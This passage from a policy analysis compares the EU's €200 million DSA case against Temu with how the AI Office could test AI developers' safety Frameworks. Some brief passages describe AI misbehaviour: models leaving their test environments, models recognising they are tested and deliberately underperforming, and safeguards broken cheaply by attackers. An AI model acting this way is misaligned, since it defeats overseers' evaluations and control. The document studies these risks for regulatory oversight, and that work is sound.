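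The AI Office can ask its third question without winning this argument. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code, so their Frameworks also cover the models they already sell. If an escape exposed a mistake in a Framework's approach, it could affect released models too. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A case about the risk assessment for a released model would be easier to defend in court than one about the escape alone.

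### Questions that suit both kinds of company

In March 2024 the Commission asked platforms mainly about content, such as false answers, deepfakes and material that could deceive voters. Since August 2026 it has asked AI developers mainly about control over the model, including who could steal it, who may test it and whether it can leave its test environment. A reviewer therefore could not reuse the platform questions unchanged for AI developers.

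The kinds of evidence behind the questions vary less, and five would be useful in almost any review of a Framework or a Model Report. The examples here are based on the weaknesses that readers found in the platforms' reports and on the incidents at AI companies.

| Evidence | From a platform | From an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying data | The sample behind a claim that automated moderation is 98% accurate | Results from every run of a test for dangerous abilities, including runs the company discarded |
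| Internal versions | The risk assessment that staff used, if it differs from the report | The outside evaluators' full findings and the company's internal reply |
| Reasons for a threshold | Why a remaining risk counts as "medium" and not "high" | Why a test score is too low to require stronger safeguards |
| Evidence that a measure works | How much less teenagers use the app at night after it adds reminders | How often testers get past a safeguard before and after an improvement |
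| Changes after an incident | What the platform reassessed after a banned product came back on sale | What the company changed in its Framework after a model left its test environment |

The Commission has already asked for some of these. It ordered Microsoft to provide internal documents and data, and it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about changes after an incident. The AI Office should have less need to ask for internal versions than outside readers of platform reports do, because signatories of the Code must give it the unredacted Framework. But it might not receive the discussion behind the text, such as an email in which a safety researcher objected to the release.

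Asking for such material could make the company's own assessment worse, because employees who expect the regulator to read every draft may stop writing down their doubts. Requesting only the documents that informed one decision would do less damage than requesting everything.

The reasons for a threshold matter more with AI developers than with platforms. A platform's rating is one of many judgements in a long report, and the service keeps running whatever the rating is. A developer may decide whether to release a model, and with which safeguards, by checking whether a test result falls below a threshold the company chose. If that threshold is far too high, even perfect test data won't reveal the problem. The AI Office should therefore ask why the company chose it, which alternatives the company considered and whether the threshold has moved since an earlier model came close to it.

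Platforms can often show that a measure works more easily than AI developers can, because they can compare millions of users with and without a feature. Nobody can count the biological attacks a safeguard prevented, so an AI developer can only report how the safeguard performed in tests. The AI Office therefore also needs to know how hard the testers tried, how long they had and whether they were allowed to use the methods a real attacker would use.

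The company being questioned supplies all five kinds of evidence. The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and their co-signatories pointed out in an open letter, summarised by Uuk, that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those claims, including claims about computing power and test results. They also want the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. The procedural rules for evaluations and fines have been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, so the AI Office no longer has to rely on a company's own answer.

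## Testing an assessment against outside evidence: the Temu case

The Commission can also compare a risk assessment with evidence it gathers itself. It has done this most openly in its case against Temu, an online marketplace owned by the Chinese company PDD Holdings. On 28 May 2026 the Commission fined Temu €200 million for failing to assess the risk of illegal products properly. This was the first DSA fine for a poor risk assessment. Temu had delivered a report, so the Commission had to prove that the report was inadequate. The Commission had an independent testing organisation buy products from Temu and examine them.

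### Two years from designation to fine

Temu began selling to EU consumers in April 2023. PPC Land's *EU hits Temu with €200M DSA fine over illegal product risk failures* (2026) reports that the Commission designated it as a very large platform on 31 May 2024. By September, Temu reported 92 million monthly users in the EU, about twice the threshold for designation.

BEUC, a European federation of consumer groups, had complained to the Commission about Temu that May. BEUC's *Commission’s findings on Temu is a first step* lists the three breaches alleged in the complaint: Temu did not make its traders traceable enough, used manipulative design and did not explain how it recommended products. None concerned risk assessment, because Temu did not yet have to make one. The complaint helped trigger the investigation, but the Commission had to establish separately the breach for which it fined Temu.

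| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 May 2024 | The Commission designates Temu |
| 28 June 2024 | The Commission sends its first formal request for information |
| Late September 2024 | Temu submits its first risk assessment report |
| 11 October 2024 | The Commission sends a second request |
| 31 October 2024 | The Commission opens formal proceedings |
| 28 July 2025 | The Commission issues preliminary findings on the risk assessment |
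| 28 May 2026 | The Commission adopts a non-compliance decision and fines Temu €200 million |
| 26 October 2026 | The Commission accepts Temu's action plan |
| 17 November 2026 | The Commission issues new preliminary findings, on mitigation |

The Commission sent its first request three months before Temu's report was due, so that request can't have been about the report's quality. It sent the second about two weeks after the report arrived and opened proceedings 20 days later, so it evidently had doubts about the assessment within weeks. The Commission then took nine months to issue preliminary findings and another ten to reach a final decision.

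The proceedings covered illegal products, addictive design, the transparency of Temu's recommender system and researchers' access to data. The fine concerns only the assessment of illegal products.

### General facts about online shopping

According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), the 2024 assessment fell short in three ways. First, Temu relied on general information about e-commerce risks. The Commission expected specific evidence about Temu's own service, including public reports and product tests. In July 2025, the Commission had already called the assessment "inaccurate" and too dependent on general industry information (Fortune, 2025).

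Campaigners had made a similar complaint about the social networks' reports. As an invented example, a marketplace could write that toys sold online sometimes have small parts that a baby might swallow. This would be true of Amazon, AliExpress and Temu, but a reader would not learn from it how many toys on Temu have such parts, which sellers offer them or how many families buy them.

A reviewer can find this fault largely by reading the assessment and checking it for facts about the company's own service. The reviewer must also show that better evidence was available or that the company could have obtained it. Here the Commission could draw on Temu's replies to its two requests and on information from third parties, but it has not published either.

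BEUC's product tests are the best-known outside evidence. *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that BEUC found phthalates, chemicals linked to reproductive harm, in toys at up to 240 times the legal limit. A BEUC manager told Jahangir that the group's research had also found risks in jewellery, shoes, clothes, cosmetics and materials that touch food.

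However, BEUC published these results in February 2025, about five months after Temu submitted its first assessment. Some of the tests may have been public earlier, since BEUC describes the collection as "last updated" that month, but Temu could not have cited any results produced after it submitted the assessment. The tests are more relevant to Temu's interim risk assessment of 2025, which the Commission also used in its decision.

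Temu could gather evidence without waiting for BEUC. A marketplace can order a sample of products from its own site and send them to a laboratory, much as the Commission's testers did. It can also examine its records of returns, complaints and removed listings. A small company might find this burdensome, but Temu had more than 90 million users in the EU.

### How often shoppers encounter illegal products

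The Commission next objected that Temu had "seriously underestimated" how often EU consumers were likely to encounter illegal items. To prove this, the Commission needed evidence of the real frequency.

The Commission's main evidence came from a mystery shopping exercise. An independent testing organisation, acting for the Commission, bought products as an ordinary customer would, without the sellers knowing that the products would be checked. By July 2025 the Commission had preliminarily concluded from the results that shoppers were "very likely" to find products that broke EU rules, such as baby toys and small electronics (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2025).

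According to the final decision, a "very high percentage" of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests. In Cyprus Mail's *EU fines Temu €200 million over unsafe products* (2026), a senior Commission official says that some overheated and caught fire. The decision also found that a "high percentage" of the baby toys posed risks of medium to high severity, because they contained too much of certain chemicals or had detachable parts that could suffocate a child. Politis' *EU Fines Temu €200 Million Over Dangerous Products and Failed Safety Checks* adds that jewellery and accessories carried risks of wrong labelling and hazardous materials.

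The Commission's press release omits the failure rates, how many products the testers bought, how they chose them and what Temu had estimated. The press coverage repeats its phrases without adding figures. BEUC's figure of 240 times the limit shows how bad the worst result was, but not what share of the toys failed.

An outsider cannot check from the press release alone how large Temu's underestimate was. The missing numbers may be in the decision itself, which Article 80 of the DSA requires the Commission to publish, but the published text may omit them if the Commission treats them as confidential.

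How the testers chose the chargers matters most. If they picked ones that already looked suspicious, the failure rate would be higher than for chargers on Temu generally. Even a random sample of chargers would be weak evidence about other products, such as shirts or garden tools.

But a marketplace can expose most of its users to illegal products even if the great majority of its listings are lawful. As an invented example, suppose that 5% of the listings a shopper sees are for chargers and that 60% of those chargers are unsafe. At least 3% of the listings are then unsafe, even if every other product is safe. A shopper who looks at 50 listings, mixed at random, has a 78% chance of seeing at least one unsafe charger. Bad results in one category could therefore support the Commission's statement about what consumers are likely to encounter.

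The Commission also used data from customs and from market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that check whether goods on sale are safe. These data showed high rates of non-compliance among Temu's products in the categories tested. They are useful because officials collected them during their normal work, but customs officers tend to open parcels they already suspect, and consumer groups tend to test products they expect to fail. All these sources may therefore overstate non-compliance, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it first appears.

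Article 34 requires diligence, not a perfect forecast, so the case rests on more than the test results. Even a careful study can produce a wrong estimate, and a guess can happen to be right. The test purchases indicate that Temu's estimate was far too low, and the company's reliance on general information helps explain why. Together, these findings are much stronger evidence of a lack of diligence than either would be alone.

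### Recommendations and influencers

The third objection was that Temu had not properly assessed how the design of its service could spread illegal products. The Commission gave as examples Temu's recommender systems and the programmes through which affiliated influencers promote its products.

Recommender systems and affiliate programmes can both turn a few unsafe listings into many sales. If a dangerous toy sells well because it is cheap, a recommender system that favours popular products may show it to more parents. Temu's affiliate programme pays online creators a commission when they bring in sales, so a creator can profit from recommending a charger without knowing whether it is safe.

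The Commission has not published any measurement of how much either feature increased the sale of illegal products. It did not need one to find this fault, because Article 34 expressly requires platforms to consider whether their recommender systems influence the risks. The Commission can tell whether a proper analysis of that question is missing by reading the assessment.

Measuring the effect would take more work. Testers could create simulated shoppers, as Solarova and colleagues suggested for audits, and record whether Temu shows more unsafe toys to an account that has already looked at one. The evidence the Commission has listed includes no such experiment.

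Influencers are a less obvious part of a platform's design, because they often promote products on other companies' services. Catalina Goanta, an associate professor at Utrecht University, told Jahangir that this was the first time the Commission had acknowledged influencer marketing as a risk factor under Article 34. She thinks a marketplace must show that it controls the consequences of its operations even where they extend to other systems.

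Her view is reasonable for an affiliate programme, since Temu decides who may join and what it pays them. It would be harder to hold Temu responsible for a creator who recommends its products without any connection to the company. The press release does not explain how the Commission would distinguish between the two cases.

### Temu's reply

Temu disagreed with the decision and called the fine disproportionate. It told Jahangir that the decision related to its first DSA assessment, in 2024, and did "not reflect the current state of our systems". It said it had cooperated throughout and had since strengthened its risk assessment, governance and user protection.

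Temu has a point about the first assessment. The Commission had published no template, the European Board for Digital Services had not yet produced its first overview of risks, and better-established platforms had also written generic reports. Temu had only four months after designation to complete the assessment.

However, a lack of guidance does not explain why Temu relied on information about other marketplaces when it could have tested its own products. The Commission's decision drew on Temu's 2025 interim report as well as the 2024 assessment, but the three published criticisms all refer to 2024, and the Commission has not said how much the later report had improved. Better work in 2025 could shorten the period of the breach, but Temu would still have been in breach before then.

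It is harder to judge whether the fine was disproportionate. The Commission said it considered the nature and duration of the breach and the number of EU users affected, but its press release does not show how these factors led to €200 million. The amount was far below the legal maximum of 6% of worldwide turnover.

Temu could have challenged the decision in court. *EC fines Temu €200m over DSA breaches tied to illegal products* (Mishra, 2026) quotes the company as "considering all available options". Slaughter and May's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million under the DSA* says Temu could appeal to the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, and notes that X had already challenged its own fine there. The German broadcaster DW also mentioned that option.

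No challenge by Temu was publicly known by early December 2026. The time limit for such a case is normally two months and ten days, so it would have expired in August. Without a challenge, the Commission avoids a long dispute, but no judge is likely to review its three criticisms. X's appeal concerns other duties under the DSA and may never address what makes a risk assessment adequate.

### The action plan

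Temu had until 28 August 2026 to submit a plan to remedy the breach. The European Board for Digital Services then had a month to give its opinion, and the Commission had another month to decide. The Commission accepted the plan on 26 October, as Euronews reported that day in *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026).

The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) lists the five measures. Temu promised to:

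1. carry out a risk analysis specific to its own platform;
2. use "reliable metrics" to check whether its safeguards reduce the risk of illegal content;
3. assess the limits of its content moderation;
4. examine whether its recommender systems may increase the spread of illegal products;
5. examine how people might deliberately manipulate the service to spread illegal products, for instance when sellers use Temu's own features to promote them.

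The first and fourth measures correspond to faults in the 2024 assessment. The second could be the most useful to a reviewer, depending on which metrics Temu chooses. A count of removed listings would be as hard to interpret as TikTok's removal figures. If Temu bought a random sample of chargers every month and published the share that failed safety tests, anyone could see whether the marketplace was getting safer.

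The published list does not mention influencers, even though the Commission had criticised Temu for neglecting them. Goanta had suggested that Temu could require its affiliates to get certified through advertising industry bodies, which train influencers in their legal duties. The full plan may deal with affiliates under one of its broader headings.

Temu must also produce an interim risk assessment covering the six months to 30 November 2026. The Brussels Times wrote that Temu had four months to produce it, while EconoTimes' *EU Gives Temu Four Months to Carry Out Digital Services Act Plan* (2026) applied the four months to the whole plan and treated the assessment as separate. If the four months run from 26 October, they end in late February 2027.

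The six months began around the start of June, just after the fine, and the Commission accepted the plan almost five months later. The interim assessment can therefore show whether Temu has learned to use evidence about its own marketplace. It will be a poor test of whether the new measures work, because only the last five weeks come after their approval. EconoTimes also pointed out that acceptance did not prove that Temu had completed the measures or reduced consumers' exposure to illegal products.

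### From the assessment to the safeguards

Three weeks after accepting the plan, the Commission issued a second set of preliminary findings against Temu. These concern Temu's mitigation measures under Article 35, according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*, published on 17 November 2026. Jahangir had written in May that the fine closed one of the four parts of the investigation, but the new findings show that the Commission had dealt with only half of the part on illegal products.

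The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026) reports that the Commission criticised three kinds of safeguard.

Temu asks sellers for test reports on a very small share of products, and often does not check them. It classes toys, electronics and cosmetics as high-risk but does not prioritise them in physical inspections. It has often failed to act on the results of spot checks, and it has not increased inspections as the number of listings has grown.

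**Content moderation.** Temu's moderation seems to focus more on the information in a listing and the company's own terms than on whether the product is safe. An accurately described charger could pass this kind of review and still catch fire. Temu compares new listings with ones it previously found non-compliant, but this system does not focus enough on unsafe products. The number of human moderators has also not kept up with the number of listings.

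A trader can commit many serious infringements, including selling products that fail safety checks, before Temu suspends any of the trader's stores. If Temu closes one store, the trader can keep selling through others.

Product tests alone could not have supported most of these criticisms. A tester who buys a dangerous toy learns that it got through Temu's controls, but not whether Temu asked for a test report, inspected the toy or knew about the seller's record. That requires information about the company's internal workings, which may help explain why the mitigation findings came 747 days after the Commission opened its proceedings, while the findings on the assessment came after 270.

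The two cases are also connected in substance, because a marketplace that believes very few of its chargers are unsafe may honestly think it needs very few checks. Now that the Commission has ruled that Temu seriously underestimated the risk, Temu can hardly use its 2024 estimate to defend its level of checking. But a good assessment would not have guaranteed good safeguards. Temu recognised toys and electronics as high-risk and still, in the Commission's provisional view, did not inspect them first.

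Officials have not always kept the two duties apart. When the Commission announced the fine in May, one official told reporters that the case was about whether Temu had the means to detect illegal items and keep them from European consumers, not about "100 or 200 illegal products". That description fits the November findings better than it fits a decision on risk assessment.

Temu disagrees with the new findings too. A spokesperson said the company makes significant efforts to reduce the risk of illegal products and expects an "amicable resolution" (AsiaOne, *EU charges Temu for not doing enough to stop illegal product sales*, 2026). Temu may now examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult the Board. If the Commission confirms its view, it can impose a second fine.

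BEUC called the November findings a direct result of its 2024 complaint. That may overstate the complaint's influence, since its three legal grounds were traceability, manipulative design and recommender transparency, and the Commission's criticisms cover much else. Still, BEUC's product tests and its call for stronger consumer protection were closely related to what the Commission eventually investigated.

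Temu settled a separate dispute under consumer protection law on 26 November. The European Commission's *Temu commits to complying with EU consumer protection rules* (2026) reports that the company promised national authorities it would end fake discounts, pressure selling and games such as "spin the wheel" that shoppers had to play to enter the marketplace. These promises may reduce the concerns behind the DSA investigation of Temu's addictive design, but they do not establish whether Temu assessed its risks properly.

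### What the decision means for other platforms

The Commission designated Temu in May 2024, more than a year after the first group of services, so Temu was not among the 19 that published the first risk assessment reports late that year. The decision against Temu therefore does not settle whether the reports from Facebook, YouTube or X were adequate, even though critics found similar weaknesses in them.

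It is also unclear how much worse Temu's assessment was than those reports. The Commission found three faults and has not said whether one alone would have been enough for a breach, so a platform with good data about its own service but a thin analysis of its recommender system could argue that its case is different. The Commission has also not said how large an underestimate must be to count as a failure of diligence.

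The case matters most to other marketplaces, because testers could easily repeat the exercise with their products. In an analysis published in November 2026, BEUC concluded that Shein, AliExpress and Amazon were also failing to take appropriate measures against non-compliant products. The Commission had already opened proceedings against Shein in February 2026, partly over illegal products.

The harm from a social network may depend on what a person sees over weeks, so there is no equivalent of buying a charger and testing it. The Commission has nevertheless started to criticise social networks' risk assessments for similar faults. In its preliminary findings of 6 November 2026 on TikTok's "rabbit holes", it criticised the assessment of a recommender system, as it did in its third objection to Temu.

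The 3 December preliminary findings on scam advertisements at Meta are closer to the second objection, since they concern how severe and probable the risk was. Meta has less excuse than Temu because it had four annual reports in which to improve.

The Commission had also issued preliminary findings against TikTok on 6 February 2026 over addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications. PPC Land reported in May that this case could still end in a fine. The November and December findings were still provisional in early December, and both companies had the right to contest them. A final decision on either set would be the first on the risk assessments of a company that published them in the first round.

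## Applying the same tests to an AI safety framework

The Commission found that Temu had relied on general information, underestimated a risk and neglected the design of its own service. The AI Office could look for the same faults in a developer's Framework. It also has a better starting point than the Commission had, because the Code of Practice lists what a Framework must contain, while Temu had no template for its first assessment.

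### What the Code requires

Measure 1.1 of the Code's safety chapter, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires a "high-level description" of everything the company does or plans to do about systemic risk, along with several listed items. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, wrote an example framework that marks which parts come from the general requirement and which from the list. The table below adds detail from the Code's other measures.

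| Part of the Framework | What a reviewer can check | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification (Measures 2.1 and 2.2) | The process covers the four compulsory risks and includes scenarios for each identified risk | Which other risks are systemic, and how detailed the scenarios are |
| Evaluation triggers (1.1 and 1.2) | The company names the points at which it runs extra, lighter tests, and gives reasons | How far apart those points are |
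| Criteria for acceptable risk (4.1) | Each compulsory risk has measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including one that the model has not reached | Where each tier begins, and how much risk is acceptable |
| Forecasts (1.1) | The company estimates when it will have a model in a higher tier, and states its assumptions | The forecasting method |
| Safety mitigations (1.1 and 5.1) | The company describes the safeguards for each tier | Which safeguards to use, and when they are "sufficiently robust" |
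| Security mitigations (6.1 and 6.2) | The company names the attackers it wants to keep out, including outside criminals and insiders | Whether to plan for stronger attackers, such as foreign governments |
| Outside input (1.1) | The company explains whether governments or others influence its decisions to proceed | Whether to seek such input |
| Responsibilities (8.1) | The company assigns all four responsibilities for risk | Who holds them |
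| Updates (1.3) | Each new version has a number, a date and a log of changes with reasons | Whether a change in circumstances calls for an update |

The requirements in the middle column leave less room for argument than the DSA does. A company's scale must include at least one tier above its newest model. The Code is especially precise about outside criminals. The company must plan for a group comparable to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation.

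The right-hand column contains the harder questions. The company must justify its tiers and include a safety margin, but the Code sets no maximum probability of a disaster. Suppose one developer requires its strongest safeguards once a model can help a beginner through half the steps of making a biological weapon, and another requires them only once the model can help with all the steps. Both tiers are measurable, but the second developer could release a much more dangerous model with weaker safeguards.

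The developer's freedom is limited because the Framework must be "state-of-the-art", which the Code defines as going beyond accepted best practice. If several competitors already set tighter tiers, the AI Office could argue that looser ones fall short. That argument would be weaker if all developers had loose tiers.

Some of the details a reviewer needs will be in the Model Report rather than the Framework. The report has to contain all the test results relevant to understanding a model's risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The company must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its case for releasing the model would no longer hold, which is useful because it puts those conditions in writing in advance.

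It also matters which document contains a promise. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracked three areas of dangerous capability. In May 2026 the company published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with risk tiers for all four of the Code's compulsory risks. OpenAI (2026) explained that the second document shows how its practices fit the Code and a Californian law, while the first remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI might therefore treat a promise that appears only in the first document as voluntary.

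### Four questions from the Temu case

The Commission's objections to Temu's assessment translate into four questions about a Framework:

1. Is it specific to this developer's models?
2. Does it rest on evidence?
3. Does it fit what outsiders observe?
4. Does it cover how design and deployment raise the risk?

Results on these tests vary widely between real frameworks, and sometimes within a single one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) collects passages from 12 companies. Most of the passages below come from that study and from 2025 versions of the frameworks, some of which the companies have since revised.

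OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself is precise and specific to the developer. It would apply if OpenAI could make an advance as large as the one from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and could keep this up for several months. The threshold refers to OpenAI's own models and pace of work, so another company couldn't simply copy it. A reviewer could ask for the dates and test scores behind it. A reviewer should also ask whether it would come too late, since several months of such progress could produce a much more capable model before anyone was sure that OpenAI had crossed the threshold.

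By contrast, xAI wrote in its August 2025 framework that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" and gave no details. Like Temu's general facts about online shopping, this statement is too general, since any company could write it. A reviewer could not tell from it whether a thief could copy one of xAI's models.

**Evidence.** A number can make a passage look better supported than it is. For deliberate misuse, xAI set a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither company stated what probability of such an event it would accept, so a one-in-ten chance and a one-in-a-million chance would both be compatible with the text. None of the 12 companies documented how it set its risk tolerance.

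But xAI did better at describing how an attack might happen. It set out five steps in making a biological or chemical weapon with AI, and Stelling and colleagues called this the best example of a published risk model. A developer with such a list can test how much its model helps at each step, and a reviewer can see whether the developer skipped one.

**What outsiders observe.** The draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those thresholds in cyber evaluations, and the framework's final version in August no longer contained them. xAI may have had a good reason for removing them, such as finding that the tests were poor. Under the Code, a company that removed a threshold from a confirmed Framework would have to explain why in its log of changes, but this rule might not apply to changes between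 a draft and the first final version.

Outsiders can also test the safeguards directly. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that, under identical conditions, the safeguards of two leading models held while those of two others each broke for under $300. If a company calls its safeguards robust and an outsider can defeat them that cheaply, the AI Office has good reason to ask how the company tested them.

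**Design and deployment.** A model can become more dangerous when its developer gives it internet access, lets it work without supervision or allows anyone to download it. The Code lists these as possible sources of risk, along with the number of users and how easily someone could remove the safeguards. These factors correspond to Temu's recommender systems and influencer programmes.

In its framework, Microsoft makes a useful commitment to test models again at least every six months, to account for better tools and fine-tuning (extra training that adapts a finished model). Google DeepMind wrote only that it may update its mitigations "if deemed necessary" based on monitoring after release. Seven of the 12 companies barely addressed how later improvements such as better tools could make a released model more capable. Ten barely considered changes outside the model, such as attackers becoming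 more skilled.

### How reviewers have scored frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, a French organisation that studies AI risk management, also scored the 12 frameworks. They took 65 criteria largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped them under four headings of equal weight:

- **identification**: does the company look for both known and unknown risks, and work out how they could cause harm?
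- **analysis**: does it state how much risk it accepts, and set measurable thresholds?
- **treatment**: does it specify its safeguards and check that they keep working?
- **governance**: does it say who decides, who can object and who audits?

Each framework received a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion. A firm promise scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". The table shows the results for seven large developers, the median of all 12, and the score a company would get by adopting the best practice found for every criterion.

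| | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Median of all 12 | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
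| Best practices combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The low scores are partly due to the demanding standard, which the team called aspirational. The bottom row is more useful to a regulator because every practice in it already appears in some company's framework, so a developer would find it hard to argue that any of them is impossible. Analysis has the lowest figure in that row, so the industry as a whole is weakest at deciding how much risk is too much. The Code also leaves developers the most freedom in that decision.

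These scores measure what companies wrote, not how well they manage risk. Stelling and colleagues acknowledged that a company could score well for having a threshold even if the threshold was far too high. A careful company that publishes little would score badly. SaferAI also had a possible conflict of interest because it helped the technology company G42 write its framework, which then came third with 24%. The team disclosed this and published its reasons for every score, so anyone can check them.

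Rankings also depend on which evidence reviewers use. Meta finished slightly ahead of Google DeepMind in this study, but the website AI Lab Watch, which also considered evidence beyond the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of summer 2026 is broader still. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, reports that seven experts graded nine companies and placed Anthropic first. They used 37 indicators in six areas, according to *Ningún laboratorio de IA pasa de un C+* (2026), from the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. These grades can help the AI Office decide which companies to question first, but an overall grade does not show which part of a Framework is inadequate.

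Scoring can also reward the wrong behaviour. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy that had earned the highest score. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, argued that honesty about constraints is better than retaining commitments the company won't follow. A review that gives points for firm promises would penalise that honesty. But a company could use the same argument to drop any promise that became inconvenient. The AI Office should therefore ask what changed between the old promise and the new one, and whether the risk is still acceptable without the old one.

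The rewritten policy is also firmer in places. According to Anthropic's change log, since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic from outside its management, has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. This addresses one weakness of the DSA audits, in which the platform alone chooses its auditor.

### A worked example: a claim about safeguards

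None of the 12 companies promised a measurable limit on how often its safeguards would fail. AI Lab Watch similarly complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the framework's sections on safeguards generally did not state how much assurance the safeguards had to provide. The following example is therefore invented.

Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards against helping with biological weapons fail in under 0.1% of attempts. Experts working for the AI Office try 200 times and get dangerous help 12 times. That is a failure rate of 6%, or 60 times the claimed maximum, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.5% to 10%. Bad luck can't explain the difference, because if the true rate were 0.1%, two or more failures in 200 attempts would occur less than 2% of the time.

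The developer's claim could still be correct, because the two tests may not have measured the same thing. The reviewer needs to compare at least four details:

- **The people.** The developer may have counted requests from ordinary users, while the AI Office used experts who know how to get past safeguards.
- **The attempt.** The developer may have counted single messages, and the experts whole conversations.
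- **The failure.** One side may have counted any forbidden sentence, and the other only instructions that would really help an attacker.
- **The version.** The developer may have tested the model with an extra filter that some business customers do not have.

The definition of an attempt could explain the entire gap. If each message independently has a 0.1% chance of getting past the safeguards, and an expert sends 60 messages in a conversation, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^60, or about 5.8%. Both figures would then be accurate, but the higher one would be more relevant to the risk, because someone who wants to build a weapon will not give up after one message.

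Even if the experts had failed all 200 times, the test would not have confirmed the developer's claim. If a safeguard fails with probability p, the chance that it holds in all n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the upper limit on the failure rate that the test supports with 95% confidence. For 200 trials without a safeguard failure, the limit is 1.5%, which is 15 times the claimed maximum of 0.1%. It would take about 3,000 such trials to support a claim of 0.1%, and about 3 million to support a claim of one in a million.

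The trials also have to be independent. Three thousand rewordings of one request give much less information than 3,000 different attacks. Real attackers learn from their failures, and once one finds a method that works, others can copy it. The average failure rate may stay low even though anyone who knows the method succeeds almost every time. FAR.AI therefore estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to break a model's safeguards reliably. That may be a better measure for a Framework, because it describes what a determined attacker can do.

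A few hundred attempts can disprove a strong claim about safety, but no amount of this sampling can establish that a rare catastrophe will not happen. Chargers from Temu failed often enough for test purchases to reveal the problem. Even one disaster caused by AI would be too many, and it might depend on a combination of circumstances that no tester thinks of.

For the rarest risks, the AI Office has to examine the developer's reasoning as well as its test results. A developer might argue that two safeguards each fail 1% of the time, so both will fail together only once in 10,000 attempts. That is correct only if the failures are independent. If the same trick defeats both safeguards, they could fail together up to once in 100 attempts, and the second would add little protection.

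### What could stand in for test purchases

The closest equivalent to a test purchase is an evaluation under Article 92 of the AI Act. Christoph explains that the AI Office can evaluate a model when the information a company has provided is insufficient, or after the Scientific Panel issues a formal alert about systemic risk. The Office can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses can be fined.

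The AI Office could also buy ordinary access to a model without telling the developer who is testing it, much as the Commission's mystery shoppers did with Temu. This would test whether the safeguards work when the public uses the model. To find out everything the model could do without them, the AI Office would need the kind of access that Article 92 provides. Those capabilities matter if someone steals the model or finds a way around its safeguards.

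Unlike a charger, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. The Code calls for developers to minimise this risk in their own evaluations, for example by fine-tuning the model or giving it different tools. The AI Office will have to take the same precautions. If a model performs poorly on a dangerous task, evaluators need to know whether it was unable to do the task or avoided it.

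These evaluations take time and skilled people. The Code suggests that 20 business days is appropriate for most of them, and Christoph warned that few independent evaluators are qualified to test the most advanced models. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, but it had 38 in July 2026. The AI Office will therefore have to choose which claims to test, and it can base that choice on four sources of evidence that take less time and expertise.

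Signatories must report serious incidents to the AI Office within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. These periods begin when the signatory learns that its model was involved. The reports must eventually include a root cause analysis, which the AI Office can compare with the Framework.

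But these deadlines apply to serious incidents, not to near misses, where serious harm could have happened but didn't. The company may have to reassess its Framework or update its Model Report after a near miss, so the AI Office should ask for a list of near misses when it reviews either document.

A whistleblower may know that the company discarded an unfavourable test or released a model over a safety team's objections, which no outside test could reveal. The Code lists not retaliating against people who report risks to the authorities, but only as an example of how a healthy company behaves. In July 2025 the chairs warned that the existing legal protections had gaps and recommended a dedicated reporting channel that allowed anonymous communication. The AI Office has since opened a whistleblower tool. One person's account can be mistaken or incomplete, so the AI Office should use it mainly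 to decide which documents to demand.

**Complaints.** Businesses that build products on a model may see failures that its developer never tested for. For example, a software company might report that a safeguard stops working when its customers use a particular tool. Complaints don't reliably show how common a problem is, because most users who notice nothing wrong never write in.

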